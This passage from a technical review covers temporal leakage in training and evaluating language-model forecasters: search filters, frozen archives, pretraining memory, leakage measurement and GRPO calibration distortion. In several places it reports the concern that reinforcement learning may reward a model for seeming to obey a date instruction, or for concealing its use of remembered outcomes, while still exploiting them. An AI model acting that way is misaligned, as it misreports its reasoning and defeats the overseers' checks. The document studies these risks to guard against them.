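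Search rankings can leak later information even when every page is old and unaltered, so checking the pages themselves can't detect the leak. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid pandemic. A student could infer from such results that something important was going to happen there. Ranking pages by simple word matching, or with a model trained before the prediction date, avoids this problem, but either method may find much less useful pages.

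Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leaked information affects a forecast. They split a model's written reasoning into separate claims, estimated how far each claim moved the forecast, and checked when the claim first became public. They tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after all three models' training cutoffs. Claims that became public after the prediction date accounted for less than 1% of the total influence when the models could not search, and 17% to 19% when they had date-limited search.

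### Frozen archives and dated copies

Using copies that nobody has edited since the prediction date avoids most of these problems. OpenForecaster's news comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies websites and publishes monthly snapshots of news. The researchers collected about a million articles from 60 outlets and split them into short passages. For each question, a search model finds the five most relevant passages from articles published at least a month before the resolution date. During training, the student receives a random number of these passages, from zero to five, so it learns to work with varying amounts of evidence.

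Even with this one-month gap, the passages improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models tested. But the student's input excludes news from the final month, when much of the best evidence may appear, so it gets little training in using fresh reports. Reuters and the Associated Press do not let Common Crawl copy their articles. The archive also has to grow as newer models come out, because their training questions must concern more recent events. The search model is recent too, so its rankings could still reflect later events.

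Another approach is to give the student research tools that look ordinary but return only copies of pages from before the prediction date. Wikipedia stores every revision with its time, so a tool can return an article exactly as it stood on that date. For other sites, the tool can use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and return the latest copy from before the prediction date.

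Unlike a fixed set of passages, these tools let the student decide what to look up. But the Wayback Machine only has copies from the days it captured a page, and it has none from the right period for many pages. The student also needs a way to find pages. If a live search engine supplies the addresses, its rankings reintroduce later information. El Lahib and colleagues point to this weakness in *Bench to the Future*, a benchmark that uses Google's current ranking to choose among stored pages.

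Cutting off a financial or economic series at the prediction date does not always keep out later information, because the earlier figures may have changed since. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically revised several years of earnings. Many databases no longer report the original figures, so a student asked to forecast from the year 2000 could receive numbers that no investor had at the time.

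### Filters on a live search

Filtering live results gives the student access to far more of the web. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions while letting it search, read pages and look up data. Each result had to pass three filters before the student saw it:

1. A list of blocked domains excludes prediction markets and sites known to copy them.
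2. A program reads publication dates, drops results from after the prediction date, and deletes lines that contain later facts.
3. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, receives the question and the prediction date and decides whether to keep each remaining result. This is meant to catch undated pages and indirect hints.

The blocked list takes almost no resources but blocks only the sites that someone has thought to add. The date program can reject a whole page because of one late date. In a published example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and the prediction date was 11 June. The program rejected a Wikipedia article on the negotiations because it contained the date 18 June. In the same run, two of the three searches returned nothing.

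The judging model requires an extra call for each result and can make mistakes. Afifi and colleagues compared five such models on labelled examples. Haiku made no errors, while the other four tended to reject legitimate evidence. But in another run on the Iran question, Haiku rejected an article that the search results dated to August 2024.

During training, the student's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, since the trained student repeats fewer searches after getting empty or filtered results. The student may also have learned that searches in this environment often fail. On the live web, where searches usually return something, the same habit could make it stop searching too soon.

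*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a content filter. Four models answered 300 questions with no search, with date-limited search, and with date-limited search plus a model that removed anything mentioning later events. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing scores about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
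|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

The filter removed between 41% and 61% of the apparent benefit of search. Not all of that was leakage, because the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results and was instructed to drop even schedules and speculation about later events, which a real forecaster could have read. In one case it removed a page from September 2025 because it misdated the page to after April 2026. Across the whole project, the filter needed about four times as many model calls as the forecasting, but the calls were short and added only about 15% to the cost.

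Ma and colleagues also checked 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 137 of them. The models in the table received about seven filtered results per forecast, so if leaks occurred at random, about 9% of forecasts would include at least one. Some leaks occur because a question's recorded resolution date is later than the day the answer was published. The recorded date for the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix was 8 June, so the models could read anything published up to 7 June, including that day's race report, in which one model found the top three drivers.

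Their filter sees neither the question nor the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its filter the correct answer so that it can recognise pages that reveal it. This helps with pages whose contents change while their address and listed date stay the same. One question was how high Apple's share price would go on 23 January 2026. With unrestricted web access, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts, because sites such as Yahoo Finance keep adding prices to the same page. With the filter, its answers were between $250.90 and $252.40. Across 61 questions and five models, the filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100 compared with unrestricted access.

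Chai and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that is given the answer may also remove legitimate articles that only hint at it. This makes test questions too hard, and in training it could create a new leak. If the filter tends to remove evidence for whichever outcome occurred, the remaining articles will favor the other outcome, and the student could learn to predict the opposite of what they suggest. Visible rejection notices might also help the student guess the outcome, if pages on a subject are more likely to contain later dates when something has happened.

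Removing an updated page can also make a question too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that the page's original version may have contained evidence for the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read that evidence, but the student never sees it.

Zhang and colleagues check the model's reasoning as well as its sources. Their system drafts a forecast, splits the reasoning into claims, and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, it searches again and writes a new draft. The final forecast may use only claims that passed the check. On the 827 questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs, this reduced the influence of later information from 17–19% to about 3–4%. On 1,942 older questions, it worsened the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.015 compared with date-limited search alone, probably in part because it removed accuracy that came from leaked information.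 The system also needs several extra rounds of model calls per forecast, which would add a lot of computation over the many thousands of rollouts in a training run.

### Why leaks do more harm in training

If later information leaks into the student's input during training, it changes the model's weights. A leak during testing only inflates the score, and a developer who discovers it can repeat the test with cleaner data.

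Suppose a student produces eight rollouts on a question about an event that happened. Seven rely on legitimate news and forecast 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. The eighth searches for the result, finds it on an updated page and forecasts 99%, for a score of 0.0001. Training then reinforces searching for the result, trusting a single page and giving an extreme forecast, because these set the eighth rollout apart. The advantage persists across questions because a leaked answer is nearly always right. A reckless guess can score just as well on one question, but it scores badly on others, so its advantage averages out.

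When a question hasn't resolved yet, no source can report its outcome. A student that has learned to treat any confident report as the outcome may take an official's claim that a peace deal is nearly complete as proof of a ceasefire. If it forecasts 95% when the true probability is 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.45, which is much worse than the 0.25 it would expect from forecasting 50%.

As the student gets better at finding leaked information, its score on a test that uses the same search tools rises along with its training reward, which looks like progress in forecasting. To detect the problem, the developer needs to test the student on an archive free of later information or, better, on questions that are still open.

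Even a low leak rate could matter, because training compares rollouts within a group and rewards the best. If the student saw a later fact in 9% of rollouts, spread at random, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one such rollout. The real effect should be smaller, since leaks are likely to cluster on certain questions and many later facts are irrelevant to the answer.

The OpenForesight experiment gives the most direct evidence that leaks in training do harm, but those leaks were in the wording of the questions. The measurements of leaky search come from models that were not being trained on it. To test whether training with leaky search also does harm, researchers could train one copy of a model with date limits alone and another with strict filters, then compare them on open questions.

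Outcomes can also leak from one training question to another. Paleka and colleagues note that a student trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the earlier primary. To avoid such leaks, Turtel and colleagues presented their questions in chronological order and only once, since on a second pass the model would already have learned later outcomes. Paleka and colleagues object that this order gives practice only at short-range forecasting, because the student has always just learned what happened up to that point. The OpenForecaster researchers found no notable difference between chronological and random order, so this kind of leak may have been small in their data.

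## Outcomes the model already met in pretraining

Even a perfect archive controls only what the student reads while forecasting, not what it was pretrained on. Suppose the student must forecast, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year, and its training cutoff is June 2024. Its pretraining text includes more than a year of articles published after the prediction date. If a recession occurred, some of these articles report on it directly, and others mention it in passing, for example when a retailer blames it for weak sales. The student can learn the outcome from any of them, even if the forecasting question never appears in the text.

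Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that later events determine both a question's outcome and what people write afterwards. Searching the pretraining text for copies of the question therefore doesn't show whether the student knows the answer.

The argument for outcome labels depends on the student lacking the evidence that settles the question. If the student learned that evidence in pretraining, its best forecast is close to 0% or 100%, and the rollouts that rely most on memory earn the highest reward, even though memory doesn't help with events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues argue that such a student gains little from searching for news or reasoning about it, so training improves neither skill. They offer no experiment to support this, but it follows directly from how the reward works.

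A question can also have a prediction date before the pretraining cutoff and a resolution date after it. If the prediction date is in March, the cutoff in June and the resolution date in September, the student's pretraining data can't include the outcome, but it may include three months of developments after the prediction date. The safest training questions therefore have both dates after the cutoff.

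### How much a partial memory is worth

A student doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as one that memory has pulled part of the way towards the outcome. Let *h* be the honest forecast, which uses only legitimate information, *y* the outcome, and *w* the fraction of the distance that memory moves the forecast. Then

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

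The remaining error is *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*), so the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest forecast's score. This reduces the loss by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*). The table shows the effect for an event that happened, where an honest forecast would have been 30%.

| Pull of memory, *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
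| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the remembered outcome removes three quarters of the loss. The first tenth of the move removes 19%, while the last tenth removes only 1%. In training, the incentive to use memory a little more is therefore strongest for a model that hardly uses it yet.

Leakage also helps more when the outcome was surprising. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and a half-remembered outcome would have lowered the score by only 0.0075, compared with 0.3675 in the first example. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that received a lot of coverage. For this reason, Zhang and Stadie argue that the average contamination rate across a set of questions is the wrong thing to measure.

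The formula applies only to the Brier score, and it assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the truth. A student that confuses two elections could remember the wrong winner and do worse than an honest forecaster.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before and after its cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator concludes that it memorised their outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test that regularly adds new ones. They kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with that of human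 crowds in each half.

Four of the five models failed the check. Relative to the crowd, they did significantly better on the earlier half, with a gap of up to 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, since a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff than to later ones. This advantage is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage.

The check can also miss leakage. If the earlier questions were harder for the model, leakage could improve its scores on them just enough to match its scores on the later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on events from before its cutoff. If the evaluator assumes only that leakage doesn't make the average worse and that it stops at the cutoff, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.12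 to 1, no matter how many questions are added.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie's first remedy is to check whether a model's performance suddenly worsens at its known pretraining cutoff. A sudden drop there indicates leakage, because performance without leakage should change gradually from week to week, whereas the model's memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can underestimate even that, because the pretraining text may contain little about the last weeks before the cutoff, and some outcomes from just after it may have been nearly certain beforehand.

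The second remedy compares the model with a clean model, one that has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the first model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same two sets. The clean model's increase of 0.04 can't come from memory, so it must reflect recency or the difficulty of the questions. Subtracting it from the first model's increase of 0.08 leaves 0.04 for leakage. Adding that to 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.16 on the earlier questions.

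The clean model's performance has to depend on the questions' dates in the same way as the tested model's would without leakage, even if the two don't forecast equally well. A much weaker model may gain so little from recent knowledge that the stronger model's legitimate advantage looks like leakage. Zhang and Stadie's leakage estimate for one Qwen model was not significantly above zero with GPT-5, a well-matched comparison model, but rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

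To test both remedies, the researchers deliberately leaked outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 95 million tokens each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both copies, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

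With a single document, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's. The difference grew to about 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64. There was no measurable difference on questions with no documents. The researchers estimated *w* from how far the first copy's forecasts had moved and found values from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64. They used *w*(2 − *w*) to predict the improvement for five groups of questions, from easy to hard. With 16 documents, the prediction was within the margin of error for four of the groups. It was too high for the hardest questions, where the documents moved the forecasts less.

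The first remedy also detected the planted leakage. The score of the copy trained on the outcomes jumped by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy, and it showed no jump at a false date 120 days earlier. But the leakage improved the score by 0.024 on average, less than half the jump. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the first copy had also learned to favour No, which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, enlarging the jump. A jump is therefore good evidence that leakage occurred but may be a poor estimate of how much it improved the score.

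When the researchers tested real models, they found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 at each model's own cutoff, relative to models from other companies. They also used a more sensitive test, comparing GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made before the events took place. With this test they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 of the questions came from before that date.

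The tests that found no leakage could reliably detect it only at about 0.05 or more. In the comparison of five scoring rules, outcome training improved GPT-OSS-120B's Brier score by about 0.02. Leakage more than twice that gain could therefore go unnoticed, so developers have good reason to rule it out through their choice of dates.

### How training studies chose their dates

A model cannot have read anything written after its weights were released. Its published cutoff is a less certain limit. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model trained on historical text, notes that reported and effective cutoffs differ even for modern models. Three training studies chose their dates as follows.

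| Student | Weights released | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaBet (GLM-4.5-Air) | 28 July 2025 | Forecasts from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026 | March to May 2026 |
| *Future-as-Label* (Qwen3-32B) | April 2025 | Forecasts from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025 | Forecasts from 1 February 2025 |
| OpenForecaster (Qwen3-8B) | April 2025 | Events from January 2024 to April 2025 | May to August 2025 |

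Ye and colleagues made the safest choice by setting AlphaBet's first prediction date four days after the release of the student's weights. The student could not have read the outcomes or any earlier developments that its archive was meant to withhold. This choice excluded the months between the end of pretraining and the release, which probably contained usable questions.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) states that every training event resolved after the knowledge cutoff of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But Qwen3's developers never published a cutoff, and the earliest prediction dates are nine months before the model's release. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that Qwen3 models gave inconsistent answers when asked for their cutoff, most often October 2023 or June 2024, either of which would support the statement. The models also usually treated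 questions about 2024 as being about the future, but a model can hold an outdated view of the current date and still have read some later text. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) puts the cutoff of another model in the family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at around March 2025. If the 32-billion-parameter model has a similar cutoff, it could have read about most of its training events.

Some of the test questions may also be affected, because forecasts made in February 2025 could resolve before the April release. But the untrained model's Brier scores on the two test sets were 0.243 and 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so it can't have been recalling many of those outcomes clearly. These scores are less reassuring about the training questions, which are up to seven months older, so their outcomes had more time to enter the pretraining text. Training could also teach the student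 to make better use of faint memories.

OpenForecaster's developers knew that Qwen3 had no official training cutoff, so they trained it on events up to its release and tested it on events from later months. If the model had already learned some of the training outcomes in pretraining, part of its reward was for recall instead of forecasting, which may have made it a weaker forecaster. The test outcomes came after Qwen3's release, so the model could not have improved its test results by recalling them.

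The comparison of five scoring rules used questions starting the month after GPT-OSS-120B's published training cutoff, rather than after its release in August 2025. This added more than a year of events, but if the published cutoff is earlier than the real one, the model may have seen some of the outcomes in pretraining.

Developers could also train an older model, since more events have happened after its cutoff. But Lee and colleagues say older models are less capable and know less about recent background, which a forecaster often needs even when it can search.

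### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Developers would have far more training data if they could use events from before the cutoff. The easiest approach is to tell the model to act as if it knew nothing after a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. They worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who is president, and for 70% of questions about words whose meanings had changed.

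They worked for only 19.2% of questions where the later knowledge was relevant but the question didn't mention it. One question, with a cutoff of 2018, was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, the year planned at the time, but a model that can't set aside the pandemic answers 2021. Most forecasting questions are like this, because many later events that the question doesn't name can affect the forecast.

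Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions about indirect effects, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it instead to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. The researchers also asked a Llama model whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a pretended cutoff in or before the year of the event. The new instruction raised its success rate from 72% to 89.5%, so it still acknowledged about one event in ten that it should have treated as unknown.

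These tests examine a model's answers, but memory can also shift the probability in a forecast without producing an obvious mistake. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after them. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two sets. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, where heavy news coverage may make outcomes harder for models to ignore.

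Zhang and Stadie's work shows that a gap between older and newer questions could also come from difficulty or recency, but Li and colleagues have evidence against both. Human forecasters scored almost the same on the older and newer questions, 0.232 and 0.243 (lower is better), while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training had ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. GPT-5.1's scores hardly worsened as its knowledge aged, so recency probably explains little of DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions.

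Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal what the model has memorized. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its reasoning cited ratifications it should not have used. But such cases were rare. When told to reason step by step under the date instruction, models trained for reasoning mentioned no forbidden information in 98.8% of their responses, yet they had a larger remaining gap than ordinary models (0.097 against 0.067).

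*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found the opposite ranking, with reasoning models much better at answering as if they lacked later knowledge. The two results may be compatible, because that study counted any change in the model's answer in response to the instruction as a success. Even when the answer changes, some memory of the outcome can still shift the model's probabilities. Even *w* = 0.3 removes half the Brier loss.

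Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write reasoning that follows the instruction to ignore later knowledge while still leading to the remembered answer. They did not train models to test this, but a student rewarded for its forecasts on old events would have this incentive. The instruction doesn't change the reward, so a student that obeyed it would make less accurate forecasts and score worse than one that only appeared to obey.

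### Filtering the reasoning claim by claim

TimeSPEC, Zhang and colleagues' claim-checking system, enforces the prediction date from outside the model. The table shows its results on 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' cutoffs. The first figure in each cell is the share of the reasoning's influence that came from claims nobody could have known at the prediction date. The second is the Brier score.

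| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction, no search | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Date instruction and self-review, no search | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Without search, the leaked share on these older questions was five to nine times as high as on questions from after the cutoffs. The extra leakage must have come from the models' memory, and TimeSPEC removed most of it.

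But the method examines only what the model writes, and the model that turns the approved claims into a forecast still has the outcome in its weights. This seems to matter, because self-review removed more than a third of Kimi's measured leakage without changing its Brier score. Either the leaked claims had contributed little to the forecasts, or the model stopped mentioning what it remembered but continued to use it. Li and colleagues' findings make the second explanation plausible.

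### Training a model to respect a date

With *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie tried to train the restraint into the model. The model lists its evidence with dates, reasons from it and then gives a forecast. A second model counts leaked claims, which are those from after the permitted date. Accuracy counts toward the reward only if no rollout in the group contains a leaked claim. Otherwise, each rollout's reward is e^(−*n*/2), where *n* is its number of leaked claims, so rollouts with zero, one and two leaked claims receive 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Zhang and Stadie argue that simply adding the two rewards would not work because differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for leakage.

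Researchers trained two Qwen models to rank companies' shares by return, predict athletes' salaries and forecast court decisions. With an instruction alone, 2–13% of the models' claims came from after the permitted date. Training reduced this to 0.6–3.7%. Accuracy improved by 6–13% in five of the six combinations of model and task, but fell by 9% in the other. Training took about six hours per combination, and the finished model needs no extra calls when it forecasts. The method requires dates for every question, a reliable checker during training and a model whose weights the developer can change.

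All the training outcomes date from before March 2025, so both models could have seen them in pretraining. Once a group of rollouts is clean, the reward depends on accuracy and on how well the rollouts use the evidence they list. A rollout that uses a remembered outcome without mentioning it can then score best. TEMPO may therefore train models to hide their use of remembered outcomes rather than to stop using them.

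Zhang and Stadie conclude that the trained models were making genuine predictions, because they scored 14–45% higher on older events than the untrained models did on events from after February 2026. But the two sets of events were different, and concealed memory would also raise scores on the older ones. This explanation is especially plausible for the share-ranking test, which covers December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic upended markets in ways that nobody could have foreseen at the start. Testing the trained models on events after their cutoffs would help show whether they had become better forecasters.

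### Models that never read past a date

Pretraining a model only on text from before a chosen date keeps later outcomes out of its weights altogether. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Training took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors per model, or about 24,000 hours for all twelve.

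The researchers selected web pages by the date Common Crawl copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything from 2016. A date cutoff is harder to enforce for scanned books, because scanning can add later text. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google".

Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to follow instructions, because people or modern models usually write the example answers. For DatedGPT, a modern model turned documents from each year into about 60,000 questions and answers. It could use only words from the source document and common connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program rejected anything else.

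Yan and colleagues then measured how much later knowledge helps by having the models rate about 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When a model from before the headline's year rated each one, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had read about, the return was 0.330 points higher, a difference about a sixth larger. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) also found a modest effect on this kind of task but stressed that its size depends on the model and the application.

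A student with a 2013 cutoff could be trained on the outcomes of more than a decade of events, including booms, recessions and a pandemic. But these date-limited models are weak. The 2013 version of DatedGPT answered 23.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Such a model has little of the reasoning ability that outcome training is meant to improve. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe the accuracy of their own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on what one can forecast without leakage. A larger model would do better, but its developer would have to pay most of the cost of pretraining again for a student that lacks years of knowledge useful for forecasting today.

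### Old events that memory cannot answer

Lee and colleagues propose training on events from before a model's cutoff that it does not remember well. A model may know two facts without knowing how they compare. They cite work by Wen and colleagues, who asked models which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Without training on this task, models were right only half the time, even though they knew about the individual papers. A model trained on 7,000 pairs and given access to earlier papers chose correctly in 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff. The model could not have remembered those results, so it had learned something useful from the older pairs.

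The same approach could work for comparing two products launched at the same time, two similar companies, or the future citations of two papers from the same conference. Lee and colleagues say nobody knows whether such training would improve forecasting more generally. Developers would also need to recheck during training what the student remembers, because the student might learn from the reward to use memory traces that were too faint to use before training.

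They also propose making memory unreliable by inventing alternative outcomes. For example, SpaceX's third Starship launch succeeded in March 2024. A developer could take real news up to a date when the result was still uncertain, then have a model write articles about engine problems that lead to a failed launch. The prediction date would fall between the first invented article and the launch, so the student would have to learn from the articles which version of events it was in.

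Suppose 60% of the training examples based on this launch use the real outcome and 40% the invented one. A student that gives the real outcome a probability of 100% from memory has an average Brier score of 0.40, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.24. A student that reads the articles and recognises signs of trouble can do better still.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the starting date by having the model estimate how likely the event was at different times. But the model was already trained on reports of the result, so its estimates may be too close to the actual outcome. If the invented articles differ in style from real news, the student can learn to recognise them and predict the opposite of the outcome it memorised, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking their style. Even if the student can't tell the invented articles from real ones, they train it on a language model's version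 of how events unfold, and their labels come from that model rather than from real events.

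## How reinforcement learning uses one random outcome

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but each question has only one outcome. If an event has a true probability of 70%, the training algorithm receives only a Yes or a No and uses that to adjust the student's weights.

### One update, two possible outcomes

Suppose the student produces four rollouts on a question, with forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, −0.135, from each reward to get that rollout's advantage. It then makes every token in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.25, −0.36, −0.49 and −0.64, with a mean of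 −0.435.

| Forecast | Advantage after a Yes | Advantage after a No | Average if the true probability is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

The update favours 0.8 most after a Yes and 0.5 most after a No. It favours the correct forecast most only when averaged over both outcomes.

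The overall push on the student's forecasts is the sum of each forecast multiplied by its advantage. It is +0.035 after a Yes and −0.065 after a No. For these four forecasts, the push equals 0.1 × (*y* − 0.65), where *y* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and 0.65 is the mean forecast. Every update therefore pushes the forecasts towards the outcome, and pushes harder when the outcome was more surprising. Over ten such questions, seven Yes outcomes and three No outcomes give a total push of +0.05, which is in the right direction because the mean forecast was too low. But the average push of 0.005 is small compared with the individual pushes, so a batch of 32 such questions would push the wrong way 23% of the time.

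In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues say that comparing rollouts on the same question "reduces variance from outcome noise". In the example, the four rewards differ between Yes and No by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while the advantages, which have the mean subtracted, differ by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average squared difference falls by 64%, although the difference grows for the forecast of 0.5. Subtracting the mean removes the luck that all four rollouts share, such as a surprise that lowers every reward, but it can't remove the luck that determines which forecast scores best, because all four are scored on the same outcome.

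Sampling more rollouts doesn't reduce this randomness either. A thousand rollouts on one question would show precisely which reasoning suited that outcome, but the outcome would still be a single draw. The randomness averages out only over more questions.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean from a proper score preserves the direction of the expected update and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the number of rollouts, so four rollouts give three quarters of the full step. The proof assumes that all rollouts use the same evidence. The result is not exact for a student that searches, because it reads different articles in different rollouts.

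### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), this evens out the size of the updates across questions and makes training more stable.

A mathematics question has a fixed right answer, so a given group of answers can receive only one set of rewards. Dividing those rewards by their standard deviation changes how much the question counts relative to others, but the right answer still scores best. A forecasting question has two possible sets of rewards, one for Yes and one for No, and their standard deviations usually differ. In the example, they are 0.079 for Yes and 0.146 for No. At a true probability of 70%, the average advantages after the division are −0.64, −0.07, +0.29 and +0.42 for forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the update now favours 0.8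 over the correct 0.7.

For example, when all the forecasts lie close to 0.7, raising one by 0.01 gains about 0.006 if the event happens and loses about 0.014 if it doesn't. The gain comes 70% of the time and the loss 30% of the time, so they cancel on average, which makes 0.7 the best forecast. The standard deviations in the two cases are in the same ratio, 0.6 to 1.4, so dividing by them makes the gain and the loss equally large. The gain still comes more often, so the student's forecasts move up.

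With large groups, the student behaves as if the probability of a Yes were

(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) = 0.845.

Once the student's forecasts gather around 0.845, the ratio of the standard deviations becomes 0.31 to 1.69, and the same calculation gives a target of 0.93. The next target is 0.97, and so on towards 1. The target odds are always the student's current odds multiplied by the true odds, here 7 to 3. In effect, the division turns a proper score into a reward for being on the right side of 50%, because it drives forecasts towards 1 for any event with a probability above 50% and towards 0 for any event below that.

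Switching to the log score doesn't help. Its gains and losses near 0.7 are also in the ratio 3 to 7. The same must hold for any smooth proper score, because otherwise 0.7 would not be the best report when the true probability is 0.7.

The division causes no distortion when the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the two standard deviations are then equal. Distortion develops as training brings the forecasts closer together.

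### What the division does in practice

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first tested this on artificial data with known probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of Yes answers, and drew the answers at that rate. Their "language model" did nothing but choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. They rewarded it with the log score.

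With the division, the model learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a rate below 50% and 0.99 for every category with a rate above 50%. Without the division, its forecasts matched the true rates. Two other algorithms that don't divide, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward, while RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts.

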